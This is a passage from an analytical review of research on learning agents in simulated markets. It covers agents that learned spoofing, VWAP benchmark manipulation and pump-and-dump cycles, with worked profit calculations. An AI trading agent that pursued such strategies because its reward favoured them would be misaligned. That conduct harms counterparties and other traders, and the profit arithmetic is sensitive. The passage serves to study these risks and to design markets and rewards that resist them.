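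The paper assumes that the algorithm finds the best rule, and calls this assumption unrestrictive because standard methods such as Q-learning provably converge. But the proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state and to reduce its learning rate gradually. A firm that trains for a limited time, or replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, generally has no such guarantee.

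The income a learner would lose by missing the manipulation varies by stock. To estimate it, we ignore inventory costs and compare a policy that alternates large bids and large asks with the best policy that uses only one-unit orders. With Cisco's five-second figures, the alternating policy gets a fill in 18.1 per cent of steps and the one-unit policy in 13.7 per cent, so manipulation raises income by about a third. For Apple the figures are 60.1 and 56.8 per cent, a gain of only 6 per cent, which a learner that stopped early could easily miss. The gain from spoofing was far larger in Byrd's market.

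The preprint includes one experiment with Q-learning, in which two market makers traded in the same simulated order book. Each learner changes the market that the other faces, so the usual guarantee no longer applies. For Cisco stock, with a decision every half second and four units each at the start, one market maker eventually started no spoofing sequences, while the other averaged about 15 in 50 steps. Their large orders never opposed each other, and the preprint concludes that the first had learned to benefit from the second's spoofing.

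The researchers filled both tables in advance with values from the solved single-trader model. The experiment therefore shows that spoofing can survive further learning in a market with two such traders, but not that Q-learning would have discovered it from scratch. A learner that starts with an empty table and stops short of the best policy might never spoof, or its wrong estimates might lead it to manipulate in states where the best policy would not. Cartea and colleagues leave such failures aside because these depend on the details of each algorithm.

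## A learner that moved a benchmark to profit elsewhere

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulated a trader that, unlike a spoofer, made most of its profit outside the market it traded in. The trader held a contract whose payout depended on a benchmark, and it moved that benchmark with orders it was willing to have filled. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added a manipulator that learned its strategy through deep reinforcement learning.

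The best-known scandal of this kind concerned LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from each other. Banks with a stake in the result supplied the figures. Reformers wanted to replace it with benchmarks based on actual trades, but traders can manipulate those too. US and UK regulators fined six banks more than \$5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates. According to *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* (End, Haas and Leonard, 2026), benchmarks are the reference for trillions of dollars in commercial contracts.

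### How a losing trade can pay

The benchmark in the Michigan experiments is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. It is the total money paid in a period divided by the total quantity traded:

$$\text{VWAP} = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

where *pᵢ* is the price of trade *i* and *qᵢ* its quantity. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays the VWAP on 40,000 shares. Other people trade 9,000 shares at an average of \$50.00, which is also what the shares are worth. The trader then buys 1,000 more at \$50.50.

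| | Without the purchase | With the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Shares traded | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| VWAP | \$50.00 | \$50.05 |
| Loss on the shares | – | \$500 |
| Extra payment on the contract | – | \$2,000 |
| Net gain | – | \$1,500 |

The people who sold the shares gain \$500, and whoever is on the other side of the contract loses \$2,000.

Buying *q* shares at *d* dollars too much costs *qd* and raises the average by *qd*/*V*, where *V* is the total volume. A contract on *N* shares gains *N* times that increase, which exceeds the cost whenever *N* is larger than *V*, no matter how much the trader overpays. In the example, any contract on more than 10,000 shares would make a profit. Real contracts often cover far more of an asset than people trade while the benchmark is forming.

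Duffie and Dworczak (2014) showed in *Robust Benchmark Design* that the VWAP is the best unbiased benchmark among weighted averages of prices if the administrator cannot stop manipulators from splitting their trades. Dividing 1,000 shares into ten orders would give a manipulator more influence over an average that counted every trade equally, but not over the VWAP, which weights each price by the number of shares traded.

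### The market and the hand-written manipulator

The 2019 market has one security, ten background traders and one manipulator. Each of them visits the market at random, about 50 times over 10,000 time steps. On each visit, a trader cancels any unfilled order and places a new one to buy or sell one unit. None can own or owe more than ten units. Because every trade is for one unit, the VWAP is the average trade price.

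A trader's valuation of the next unit combines a forecast of the security's final value, which fluctuates around 100,000, with a private value that falls as the trader accumulates units. The background traders are all zero-intelligence traders, which choose random prices up to 1,000 better for themselves than their valuation.

The manipulator chooses a price in the same way and then shifts it by a fixed offset, up to raise the benchmark or down to lower it. With an offset of 2,500, its orders compare with the others as follows.

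| Order | Background trader | Pushing the benchmark up | Pushing it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid, relative to own valuation | 0 to 1,000 below | 1,500 to 2,500 above | 2,500 to 3,500 below |
| Ask, relative to own valuation | 0 to 1,000 above | 2,500 to 3,500 above | 1,500 to 2,500 below |

An upward manipulator is therefore willing to buy at a loss, and it needs to trade, because an unfilled bid leaves the average price unchanged. The detector that Byrd trained on patterns of orders and cancellations would find little signal here, because all traders in this market place and withdraw orders in the same rhythm and only the manipulator's prices are unusual.

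Its payoff is

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{market}} + \psi\beta$$

where *V*ₘₐᵣₖₑₜ is its gain or loss from trading, *β* is the final benchmark and *ψ* is its outside holding, either +40 or −40. Each one-point rise in the benchmark is worth 40 points to a manipulator with the positive holding. That is a strong incentive in a market where nobody can own more than ten units.

### Letting the other traders adapt

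Byrd's order-imbalance traders kept following the same rule however much they lost. Shearer and colleagues instead let their background traders choose among five strategies, to test whether manipulation would still be profitable after those traders had adjusted to it. The strategies differed in how much of the desired gain a trader required before accepting an available price, from 10 per cent to all of it. The manipulator could choose an offset of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

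The researchers used empirical game-theoretic analysis to look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no trader can gain by switching alone. For each assignment of strategies to traders, they ran the market at least 50,000 times and recorded the average payoffs. From these they found a candidate equilibrium among a few of the strategies, then tested it by letting one trader switch to a strategy they had left out. If the switch raised that trader's payoff, they added the strategy and searched again, repeating this until no available switch improved anyone's payoff.

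Ten interchangeable background traders, each with five possible strategies, and a manipulator with five of its own can combine in 5,005 ways. Running each combination 50,000 times would take about 250 million simulated markets. To save time, the researchers approximated the game by letting one background trader switch strategies alone while the other nine switched in three groups of three. They acknowledge that the resulting equilibria are estimates.

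Every market examined had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose the offset of 2,500. The next larger offset, 5,000, was available but evidently cost more in trading losses than it brought in.

This is a better test than placing a manipulator among traders who cannot respond, but the background traders could respond only by becoming more or less willing to accept a visible price. They could not leave the market, try to identify the manipulator, or learn from earlier trades that prices were too high.

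The researchers repeated the analysis with three combinations of price volatility and observation error, and for manipulation in both directions. The three combinations are more alike than their parameters suggest, because at each step the security's value closes 5 per cent of the gap to its long-run average, apart from new shocks. A gap of 3,000 seen 100 steps before the end should therefore shrink to about 18. The traders take this into account and, for nearly the whole run, forecast a final value close to 100,000 whatever they observe, so agreement across the three settings is only modest evidence that the result is robust.

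### Who gained and who paid

Shearer and colleagues compared equilibria with and without manipulation, and the direction of the changes matches the example with 1,000 shares.

| Measure | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Manipulator's result from trading | Falls |
| Manipulator's result including the benchmark holding | Rises |
| Background traders' combined result | Rises |
| Combined trading result of all 11 | Falls |
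| Combined result including the manipulator's holding | Rises |

The background traders gained because the manipulator gave them better prices. But the market as a whole created less value, because units went to a buyer who valued them less than the sellers did. Suppose the manipulator values a unit at 99,000 and buys it for 101,000 from someone who values it at 100,500. The seller gains 500 and the manipulator loses 2,000 on the trade, so together they lose 1,500.

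The last row of the table looks favorable only because the simulation leaves out the other party to the manipulator's contract. If the contract only transfers money, that party loses exactly what the manipulator gains on it. Including this loss cancels the benchmark term and leaves only the combined trading result, which fell. The other party's loss covers the manipulator's profit, the background traders' gains and the fall in the combined trading result.

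Who loses money matters for enforcement. Firms in the same market lost money to Coscia's trading and gave evidence against him. In the Michigan market, background traders as a group have no reason to complain about the manipulator or avoid it. The victims hold contracts elsewhere and might never look at the trades that determine their payment.

### From a fixed offset to a trained policy

The hand-written manipulator could choose how far to shift its prices but not when, so it used the same offset whether the order book was full or empty. The 2019 paper lists this as a limitation and suggests studying a manipulator that takes the state of the market into account, as a trained agent can.

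The researchers trained theirs with an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient. Q-learning compares the estimated value of every available action, which is practical for Byrd's six actions but not when the action can be any price. This algorithm uses two neural networks instead. One, the actor, takes in the state *s* and outputs a single action *μ*(*s*). The other, the critic, estimates that action's value, *Q*(*s*, *a*). Training moves the critic's estimate towards

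$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',\mu(s'))$$

This is the Q-learning target with the actor's choice in place of the maximum. Training adjusts the actor in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. If a slightly higher bid raises the estimate, the actor will bid higher the next time it is in a similar state. The algorithm explores by making small random changes to the actions. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) applies the same algorithm to a trader that profits from its own price impact.

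Moving a benchmark is harder to learn than posting a false bid because the payoff can come much later. If an agent visits the market 50 times and the contract pays at the end, a dollar of benchmark profit is worth about half a cent on the first visit with a discount factor of 0.9 per visit, and 61 cents with a factor of 0.99.

Shearer and Rauterberg explored both kinds of manipulator and report the same overall pattern as in 2019. The manipulator lost money in the market but gained more than that through the benchmark, while the combined trading result of all traders fell. The basic finding therefore does not depend on the fixed offset that the researchers wrote. This pattern covers only the direction of gains and losses, so it does not establish that the trained agent was more profitable or more harmful than the fixed-offset manipulator.

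### The holding in the reward

In this experiment, unlike Byrd's, the designer gave the agent a reason to manipulate through its reward. When *ψ* is zero, the benchmark doesn't affect the payoff, so an agent that pays more for a unit than it is worth to the agent loses money. When *ψ* is +40, the same purchase can be worthwhile because a higher benchmark increases the payoff, so the agent doesn't need to be told to raise it.

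Even a small holding can have this effect on a trader that already has other reasons to trade. Moving slightly away from the price that maximises its trading profit costs it almost nothing but still moves the benchmark. Suppose that bidding *x* cents above that price reduces trading profit by 10*x*² dollars and adds 40*x* dollars to the value of the contract. The best choice is two cents, which loses \$40 in trading profit and gains \$80 on the contract, for a net gain of \$40. With half the holding, the best choice is one cent, and it falls to zero only when the trader has no holding at all. The trader with 1,000 unwanted shares needed a much larger contract because it had no other reason to buy.

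### Keeping the holding from the algorithm

A firm could therefore train its trading agent on trading profit alone. Hiding the holding from the agent would not be enough to prevent manipulation. An agent that trained with a holding of +40 in every run would learn to push the price up even if it could not observe the holding, because doing so increased its reward. If the holding was +40 in half the runs and −40 in the rest, an agent that could not tell them apart would have no consistent direction to push. If it could observe the holding, it could learn to push the price up when the holding was +40 and down when it was −40.

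A firm can also reintroduce the outside profit when it chooses which agent to use. It might train 20 agents on trading profit alone, then keep whichever one coincided with the best result for the whole firm. This would favour an agent that happened to move the benchmark in the profitable direction. Byrd's learner took up spoofing without any outside holding, so a narrower reward removes only one incentive for manipulation.

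The main drawback of rewarding an algorithm for only one position is that this can discourage hedging, which means taking a position to offset a risk held elsewhere. For example, an airline that will need 10,000 barrels of fuel might buy futures on that amount. If the price falls by \$5, the futures lose \$50,000 and the fuel costs \$50,000 less. If an algorithm were rewarded only for the futures, its reward would include the loss but not the saving. If it was also trained to avoid risk, it would probably sell the futures and leave the airline exposed to changes in the fuel price.

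Outsiders also can't easily tell such a hedger from a manipulator. *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims*, from the litigation consultancy Cornerstone Research, notes that an airline hedging fuel or a pension fund concentrating its trades at the close can resemble a manipulator when viewed in isolation. The test in Financier Worldwide's *How to think about market manipulation* is whether a trader deliberately loses money on some trades to bias a price on which another position depends. For a trained agent, that suggests checking whether it pays more than it needs to when its outside holding would benefit. Checking only whether the holding affects its trading would flag every hedger as well.

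Some orders blur even that distinction. A bank may promise to sell a client currency at the benchmark rate before that rate is set, and then has to buy the currency itself. It profits if the benchmark ends up above the average price it paid. *Banging the close* (Saakvitne, 2016) shows in a model that the practice in its title, trading heavily as the benchmark forms, comes from simply trying to execute such orders as well as possible. The outside holding here is the client's order, and an agent needs some information about that order to execute it.

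One compromise would be to give the agent a quantity and a deadline but leave the contract's payoff out of its reward. An agent told to buy 10,000 barrels by four o'clock, and rewarded for buying them cheaply, would not be rewarded for pushing the benchmark up. However, someone else would have to calculate the quantity and revise it as the firm's exposure changed, and the agent could not weigh the cost of trading against the risk of waiting. The agent could also still gain by placing a false ask to lower the price before it bought.

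Better benchmarks would reduce the incentive to manipulate them without restricting what a hedger's algorithm can use. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) studies how to design a benchmark when the parties to a contract can manipulate it. Shearer and colleagues doubt that administrators will design better benchmarks unprompted, because a widely used benchmark is hard to displace even if it is poor, and many benchmarks earn their administrators little. The banks that supplied LIBOR's figures earned no direct revenue from it, although more than \$300 trillion of loans depended on it.

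## Learners that push the price and sell into the rise

The benchmark manipulator recovered its trading losses through a contract elsewhere. A trader without such a contract has to profit from its trades, as in pump-and-dump trading. Three groups of researchers have put learning programs into simulated markets where such a scheme could be profitable. In each group's main experiment, the program bought first and sold later, and the scheme did not require false orders.

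### Why buying slowly and selling quickly can pay

Suppose an order permanently moves the price by one cent times the square root of its size in lots of 100 shares. One lot moves the price by one cent, four lots by two cents and 16 lots by four cents. This impact is concave, meaning each extra lot in an order moves the price less than the one before.

A trader buys 16 lots one at a time, then sells them all in a single order. Each order trades at the average of the prices just before and after it. The table compares the result with linear impact of one cent per lot.

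| | Square-root impact | Linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise from 16 one-lot purchases | 16 cents | 16 cents |
| Average price paid, above the start | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| Price fall from one 16-lot sale | 4 cents | 16 cents |
| Average price received, above the start | 14 cents | 8 cents |
| Profit on 1,600 shares | \$96 | \$0 |

Under linear impact, no other timetable would help the trader. Gatheral (2008) shows in *No Arbitrage and Market Impact* that the total cost then depends only on the difference between the trader's first and last holdings. A round trip ends with the same holding it began with, so its total cost is zero regardless of the speed or order of the trades.

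Huberman and Stanzl (2004) proved the converse in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*. They define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit and show that, if permanent impact stays the same over time, only linear impact rules it out. Their definition does not require deception, so a strategy that meets it is not necessarily illegal. Their hypothetical trader has no opinion about where the price is heading but has carefully measured how trades move it.

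Temporary impact can take many other forms without creating such opportunities, but it does not remove them. In the proof, the gain from permanent impact grows with the square of the number of trades, while the cost of temporary impact grows only in proportion to the number of trades. The gain therefore exceeds the cost for a trader who can trade often enough.

Linear price impact also does not rule out profitable manipulation if its strength changes over time. For example, suppose a share starts at \$10, each share bought raises the price by \$1 in the first two periods, and trades have no impact in the third. A trader can buy one share in each of the first two periods, at \$11 and \$12, then sell both in the third at \$12 for a profit of \$1.

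### A round trip in 21 steps

Tsaknaki and colleagues built a market with concave permanent impact to see whether a learning agent would find the profitable round trip. The agent trades 21 times and must start and finish with no holding. The price follows two equations:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t$$

$$\tilde{S}_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$$

Here *vₜ* is the quantity traded at step *t*, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. *Sₜ* is the market price after the trade, and *S̃ₜ* is the price the agent pays or receives. The coefficient *θ* sets the permanent impact, and *κ* sets the temporary impact. The last term of the first equation is random noise, whose size depends on the volatility *σ*.

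The researchers set the exponent *δ* to 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the price only 26 per cent further. This impact curve is more concave than the measurements in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014), which gives exponents of about 0.5 for small volumes and 0.2 for large ones.

Consider a plan that buys *α* units in each of the first *n* steps and sells the total in equal parts over the remaining *m* steps. Its expected profit is

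$$E = A\alpha^{1+\delta} - B\alpha^2$$

$$A = \frac{\theta n}{2}\left[n+1-(m-1)\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{\delta}\right], \qquad B = \kappa n\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)$$

The first term of *E* is the gain from permanent impact, and the second is the cost of temporary impact. Because *δ* is below one, the cost shrinks faster than the gain as the orders get smaller. If *A* is positive, some sufficiently small order size is therefore profitable, and the best one is

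$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)A}{2B}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

The researchers used *θ* = 0.0001 and *κ* = 0.0003. For 18 purchases and three sales, *A* is 0.0009 × (19 − 2 × 6^0.1), or 0.0149, and *B* is 0.0003 × 18 × 7, or 0.0378. These values give a best purchase size of 0.184 units. The table compares this plan with a plan of 20 purchases and one sale.

| | 18 buys, 3 sales | 20 buys, 1 sale |
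|---|---|---|
| Units in each purchase | 0.184 | 0.070 |
| Units in each sale | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| Gain from permanent impact | 0.002316 | 0.001132 |
| Cost of temporary impact | 0.001274 | 0.000623 |
| Expected profit | 0.001042 | 0.000509 |

In the 18-buy plan, the purchases raise the price by 0.00152 in total and the three sales lower it by only 0.00030. No other plan with one buying speed and one selling speed earns more. The 20-buy plan earns about half as much because it sells everything in one trade, which accounts for nearly all of its temporary impact.

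These profits depend heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5 (square-root impact) and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed plan has an expected profit of about 0.00006, roughly 95 per cent less.

### A reward that pays for buying

The agent was not given these equations and observed only its holding, the step number and the price. It trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, the algorithm Shearer and Rauterberg used for their benchmark manipulator. After 500 training rounds, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the final step. It had to finish with no holding, so only the buying was its choice.

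The reward for each step, as printed in the paper, is

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

When the price is positive, the first term of this formula rewards the agent for buying, even though buying costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues link the agent's preference for buying to the formula. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end.

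The reversed formula is closer to a trader's actual cash flow, which is negative for a purchase. Both directions are equally profitable in this market because buying and selling have the same impact. An agent could therefore profit, without learning anything about impact, by trading steadily in whichever direction its reward favoured until the rules forced it to close the position. The direction of its trades is therefore poor evidence that it discovered manipulation.

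The size of the trades is better evidence. At any price above 0.009, the largest purchase allowed, 15 units, earns the most in a single step under the printed formula. But the variation in the agent's test results suggests that, if its purchases were equal, it bought only about 0.05 units at a time. That is close to 0.07, the best size for a plan with 20 purchases and one sale. Something in training evidently kept the orders small, although the printed formula does not explain what. The paper reports no test in which the same agent was trained under linear impact, where the best policy is not to trade. Such a test would help show whether the agent had learned to exploit concave impact.

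### Volatility and the rival that knew the equations

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the agent with a rival method that was given the two price equations but not the values of *θ*, *δ* and *κ*. The rival method estimated these from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, then calculated the best plan from the estimates. The benchmark was an optimizer given the true values. The table shows the average profit over 1,000 new round trips, in ten-thousandths. The rival method's results are also averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

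| Volatility | Learning agent | Rival, 500 orders | Rival, 5,000 orders | Optimizer with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| 0.003 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

The highest volatility is the one the researchers estimated from real data on Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, none of the methods made a profit distinguishable from luck. If the agent's true average profit was 0.0005, as at the lower volatilities, detecting it would take about 30,000 round trips.

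At a volatility of 0.003, the agent did better than both versions of the rival, and its profit was statistically significant. The rival with 5,000 orders had a result significantly different from zero in only 5 per cent of the repetitions, which is what chance alone would produce. At 0.002, the agent was still reliably profitable, but the rival with 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much on average.

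The agent's advantage over the rival with 500 orders is less impressive than it looks in the table. That rival probably lost so much because it sometimes underestimated temporary impact and placed orders that were far too large. A simple limit on order size might have prevented most of its losses. The optimizer with the true values also earned about five times as much as the agent at a volatility of 0.003, but the optimizer's profit was not statistically significant because its larger positions made the results vary more.

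The comparison excludes the cost of training the agent in a real market. One experimental order of 15 units costs 0.0675 in temporary impact, as much as the agent earns from about 135 round trips. A firm could avoid this cost by training in a simulator, but the agent would then learn the impact that the simulator's designers had assumed.

### When impact fades

The impact of a trade usually fades, so early purchases may have lost much of their effect by the time the trader sells. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, studies a market in which the price reflects all past trades, with less weight on older ones. His 2008 slides show that buying and selling at the same speed always loses money in this market if impact keeps fading, so a profitable round trip must use different speeds.

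Manipulation can be profitable even when the price impact of trades fades. If impact fades exponentially, losing the same percentage in each period, only linear impact rules out a profitable round trip. Gatheral gives an example with square-root impact in which the trader spends five-sixths of the time buying, then sells five times as fast, for an expected profit of 0.0017.

Measured impact fades more like a power of time, quickly at first and then slowly. If a trade's remaining impact after time *t* is proportional to *t*^−*γ*, a market free of manipulation must satisfy

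$$\gamma + \delta \ge 1$$

Gatheral cites estimates of about 0.4 for *γ* and 0.6 for *δ*, which put real markets right at this limit. But *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* points out that meeting the condition does not rule out price manipulation.

*Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (Lee, 2026), a September preprint, goes further. It offers a proof that, without trading costs, every exponent except one allows manipulation in this model, for any power-law decay of the impact. Lee is an independent researcher who developed the paper with substantial help from generative AI, and the proof is so recent that others need to check it.

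The preprint also describes a way to keep concave impact without allowing manipulation. In Gatheral's model, each trade has its own concave impact, which then fades. Lee instead adds up past trades, with less weight on older ones, and applies the concave function to the total. If we ignore fading, the 16 one-lot purchases in the 16-lot example would raise the price by only four cents, the same as one 16-lot purchase. Selling all 16 lots at once would reverse the whole rise, and the trader would earn nothing.

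Mastromatteo and Bouchaud (2014), with Donier and Bonart, reached a similar result by modelling the order book. Their model produces square-root impact, and they prove that it is free of price manipulation. The concave impact measured in real markets is therefore not enough to show that these schemes would work there.

According to Lee, if there is no limit on trading speed, a bid-ask spread and a cost that grows with the square of the trading speed can together make concave impact safe if both are large enough, but neither can do so alone. Tsaknaki and colleagues' market has only the quadratic cost. Adding a spread of more than about 0.0006 would make all the two-speed plans described above unprofitable.

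### Evolving a strategy

Some researchers have used evolutionary search to look for profitable strategies. An evolutionary search tries many complete strategies, scores each by its final result and uses the best to produce the next batch, whereas a reinforcement learner learns from the reward at each step. The search doesn't have to work out which actions produced a profit, which is useful when a scheme loses money at first and makes a profit only at the end. But it needs a very large number of complete trials.

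*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of successful candidates and changes them at random. Each candidate had 800 slots, each set to buy, sell or do nothing. The algorithm searched among more than 10³⁸¹ possible combinations using 15 million simulated runs.

The other 900 traders in the market based their orders on the stock's fundamental value, the recent price trend and random noise. Although nobody had told the algorithm to manipulate the price, it learned to buy early and then sell into the resulting trend.

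Here the profit came from other traders reacting to the rise, so it did not depend on the learner's own price impact being concave. *Optimal attacks* similarly argues that when price changes force some participants to trade, a market can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still allow a profitable round trip. This is because early trades trigger other people's orders later.

Mizuta also ran the search with the learner's price impact switched off, as in a backtest on recorded prices, and found no manipulation. This comparison is stronger evidence than Tsaknaki and colleagues provide, because it shows that the strategy depended on the learner's ability to move the price. It also suggests that a firm training an agent only on recorded prices is unlikely to produce one that deliberately pumps the price, although the agent could still move prices by accident. The main weakness is that Mizuta used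 only one data set and did not test the strategy on new data, so the strategy may have exploited peculiarities of that market.

### Eight years of cycles

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) evolved a neural network to trade one stock for a large investor. The market also contained 20,000 small investors who tended to buy after the price rose and sell after it fell. Each day, the network took in seven inputs, including the recent return and its own holding, and output how much to buy and how much to sell.

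The researchers used a search method called CMA-ES. In each round, it drew 40 sets of network settings from a bell-shaped distribution, tested them, and shifted and reshaped the distribution towards the most successful sets. They ran 800 rounds, testing 32,000 networks in total.

In 2,000 simulated trading days, or about eight years, the final network completed 8 to 11 cycles. An average cycle had four stages.

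| Stage | Length | What the investor did |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 26 days | Bought heavily |
| Push | 38 days | Bought and sold at the same time |
| Distribution | 130 days | Sold gradually |
| Reset | 28 days | Waited while the price returned towards normal |

The average return over 20 tests of 2,000 days each was 37.7 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year. Buying and holding lost 33.4 per cent in the same market. When the researchers extended the test to 4,000 days, the total return rose only to 43.2 per cent, which they attribute to the small investors having less left to trade. A smaller network with no memory returned about 50 per cent over 2,000 days, so the scheme did not require a sophisticated program.

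The investor's simultaneous purchases and sales were wash trades, and Zhou and colleagues wrote the simulator so that these trades would raise the price. They thus supplied manipulation as a ready-made action, as Martínez-Miranda and colleagues did with spoofing. When Zhou and colleagues tested the already trained network without this price effect, the investor still completed an average of 7.7 cycles, compared with nine before, and its return rose slightly, from 36.7 to 39.7 per cent. The finished strategy therefore did not depend on wash trading, but the test does not show that a search would have found the strategy without it.

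The reward may also have prompted the cycles. The main text gives the final return as the reward, but the supplement mentions a "cycle bonus". The researchers therefore trained another network without the bonus, and it still completed 6 to 11 cycles.

The herd of small investors appears to have mattered little. The large investor's orders outweighed theirs by about 140 to 1, and in a simplified set of equations for the same market, removing the herding reduced the price swings only from 2.27 to 2.17 per cent. Most of the opportunity seems to have come from the simulator's pricing rules, which combined square-root impact with a daily pull that closed 1 per cent of the gap between the price and a fixed value. This is approximately concave impact that fades exponentially, a combination that Gatheral had already shown to be open to manipulation.

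The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When Zhou and colleagues replaced square-root impact with linear impact in the simplified equations, the self-sustaining cycles disappeared, but they do not report evolving a new investor under linear impact. Their account of the linear case is also inconsistent. In the abstract they describe the small investors' market as always stable, while in the main text they say that moderate herding makes it unstable. Even if linear impact prevents lasting cycles, an investor might still profit from a few price swings. In their searches, the researchers found profitable strategies for investors with slightly too little capital to sustain a cycle.

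## How far the simulations describe real markets

The agents in these experiments learned their strategies in simulated markets, and a strategy that makes money there may fail on a real exchange. That depends largely on whether the simulated victims resemble real traders. Experiments with hand-written spoofers help answer this question because researchers know exactly which orders are false and can rerun the same market without them.

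### Who falls for a false bid

Wang and colleagues published the first version of their spoofing simulation in 2017 and extended it in 2021. Its "heuristic belief learning" traders, who read the order book, estimate the chance that a bid at price *P* will trade as

$$f(P) = \frac{T + A}{T + A + R}$$

where *T* is the number of recent bids at *P* or lower that traded, *A* the number of asks at *P* or lower, and *R* the number of bids at *P* or higher that went unfilled.

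Suppose *T* is three, *A* is two and *R* is five, so the estimated chance is 5/10, or 50 per cent. A false bid for 200 shares at or above *P* eventually adds 200 to *R* and cuts the estimate to 5/210, or 2.4 per cent. The estimates for prices above the false bid do not change, so the trader bids higher. Traders who ignore the order book do not make this calculation, so the false bid cannot mislead them.

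The researchers ran 20,000 pairs of markets for each setting. Within a pair, the traders arrived at the same times with the same valuations, and only one market had a spoofer, so any difference came from the false orders. Spoofing raised prices whenever the market contained book readers, and it raised them more with 28 traders than with 65. When book readers were in the majority, one another's higher bids confirmed their beliefs, and the price gap between the paired markets kept growing for much of the run. The other traders partly corrected the gap when book readers were in the minority.

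| Average across settings | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in book readers' combined gains | −184 | −238 |
| Change in other traders' combined gains | +19 | +40 |
| Profit of a buyer who resells without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Profit of the same trader with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |

The spoofer in the first two rows posted false bids but never traded, so the difference between what the traders who read the order book lost and what the other traders gained is a loss in total gains from trade. That loss was less than 1 per cent of the maximum the traders could have gained together.

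The last two rows are harder to reconcile with Byrd's results. His unrestricted learner earned about 120 times as much as an honest policy, while the false bid in these rows raised profits by 2 per cent in the smaller market and 9 per cent in the larger one. Wang and colleagues limited their spoofer to reselling a single unit, which explains part of the difference. Even so, the profit from manipulation evidently depends on the simulator, and a gain of four points would be much harder for a learner to distinguish from luck than a gain of thousands of dollars.

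When traders could adapt to the spoofer, book reading became less common but survived in most of the tested combinations of price volatility, observation error and market size. In two settings, both with 28 traders and volatile prices, nobody read the book even without a spoofer. The fall in total gains was less consistent, and the effect was unclear in the larger market when the traders' own information was poor.

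### Thin and deep markets

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a market maker to the same kind of simulation. The market maker posted eight orders on each side of the book, and the researchers varied the spread between its best bid and best offer and the gaps between its orders. Small spreads and gaps made the market deep. The spoofer kept a false bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and placed a genuine order to sell one unit at a chosen distance above its forecast of the security's final value.

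In each cell below, the first figure is the most profitable distance for the genuine ask. The second is how much more a spoofer earned when it returned to the market every 50 time steps instead of about every 167.

| Market maker's spread | Orders 10 ticks apart | Orders 50 ticks apart | Orders 100 ticks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ticks | 10 ticks, +34.5% | 40 ticks, +26.5% | 100 ticks, +20.6% |
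| 64 ticks | 40 ticks, +32.7% | 80 ticks, +21.1% | 110 ticks, +16.4% |
| 256 ticks | 100 ticks, +14.2% | 110 ticks, +18.7% | 140 ticks, +12.6% |

Spoofing was much less profitable in the deep markets. The spoofer did best there by selling often for a small gain, so speed mattered more. In the thin markets, it could wait for a buyer willing to pay 100 ticks or more above the forecast. The market maker's asks limited the profit by reducing the false bid's effect on the readers' estimates and by undercutting the spoofer's own ask. But the market maker's bids protected the spoofer by standing in front of the false order.

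Coscia and Sarao both traded in deep futures markets, and their trading resembles the high-frequency, low-profit pattern. On 4 May 2010, Sarao earned just over one tick per contract on tens of thousands of contracts. Depth therefore makes each false order less valuable, but spoofing may still appeal to someone who can repeat it thousands of times.

One of the spoofers that Gu and colleagues tested used reinforcement learning, but it learned only where to place the genuine ask; the false bid was programmed in. The researchers also compared each market with one that had no spoofer, rather than one in which the same trader placed only its ask, so the profits include whatever the ask would have earned without the false bid.

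### Changing the rules of the market

Most exchanges match orders continuously, but a frequent call market collects them over a short interval and then matches them all together. Economists proposed the design to end the race for speed between trading firms, but it also affects spoofing, because a spoofer cannot see the new best bid until the interval ends.

*The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets* (Liu, Polukarov and colleagues, 2022) tested a spoofer that placed the same false bid in both kinds of market. The table gives the results for 200 traders and the less stable of two price settings.

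| | Continuous | Clearing every 10 steps | Clearing at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofer's result | 6,664 | −20,796 | −22,267 |
| Other traders' average result | 6,049 | 6,739 | 6,874 |
| False units that traded | 3.2 | 1,457.3 | 1,667.2 |

The spoofer lost money in the call market because it could not move its fake bids before they were filled. A slow spoofer in the continuous market could suffer large losses for the same reason. When traders could choose whether to spoof, they did so with a probability of 18 to 29 per cent in the continuous market and never in the call market.

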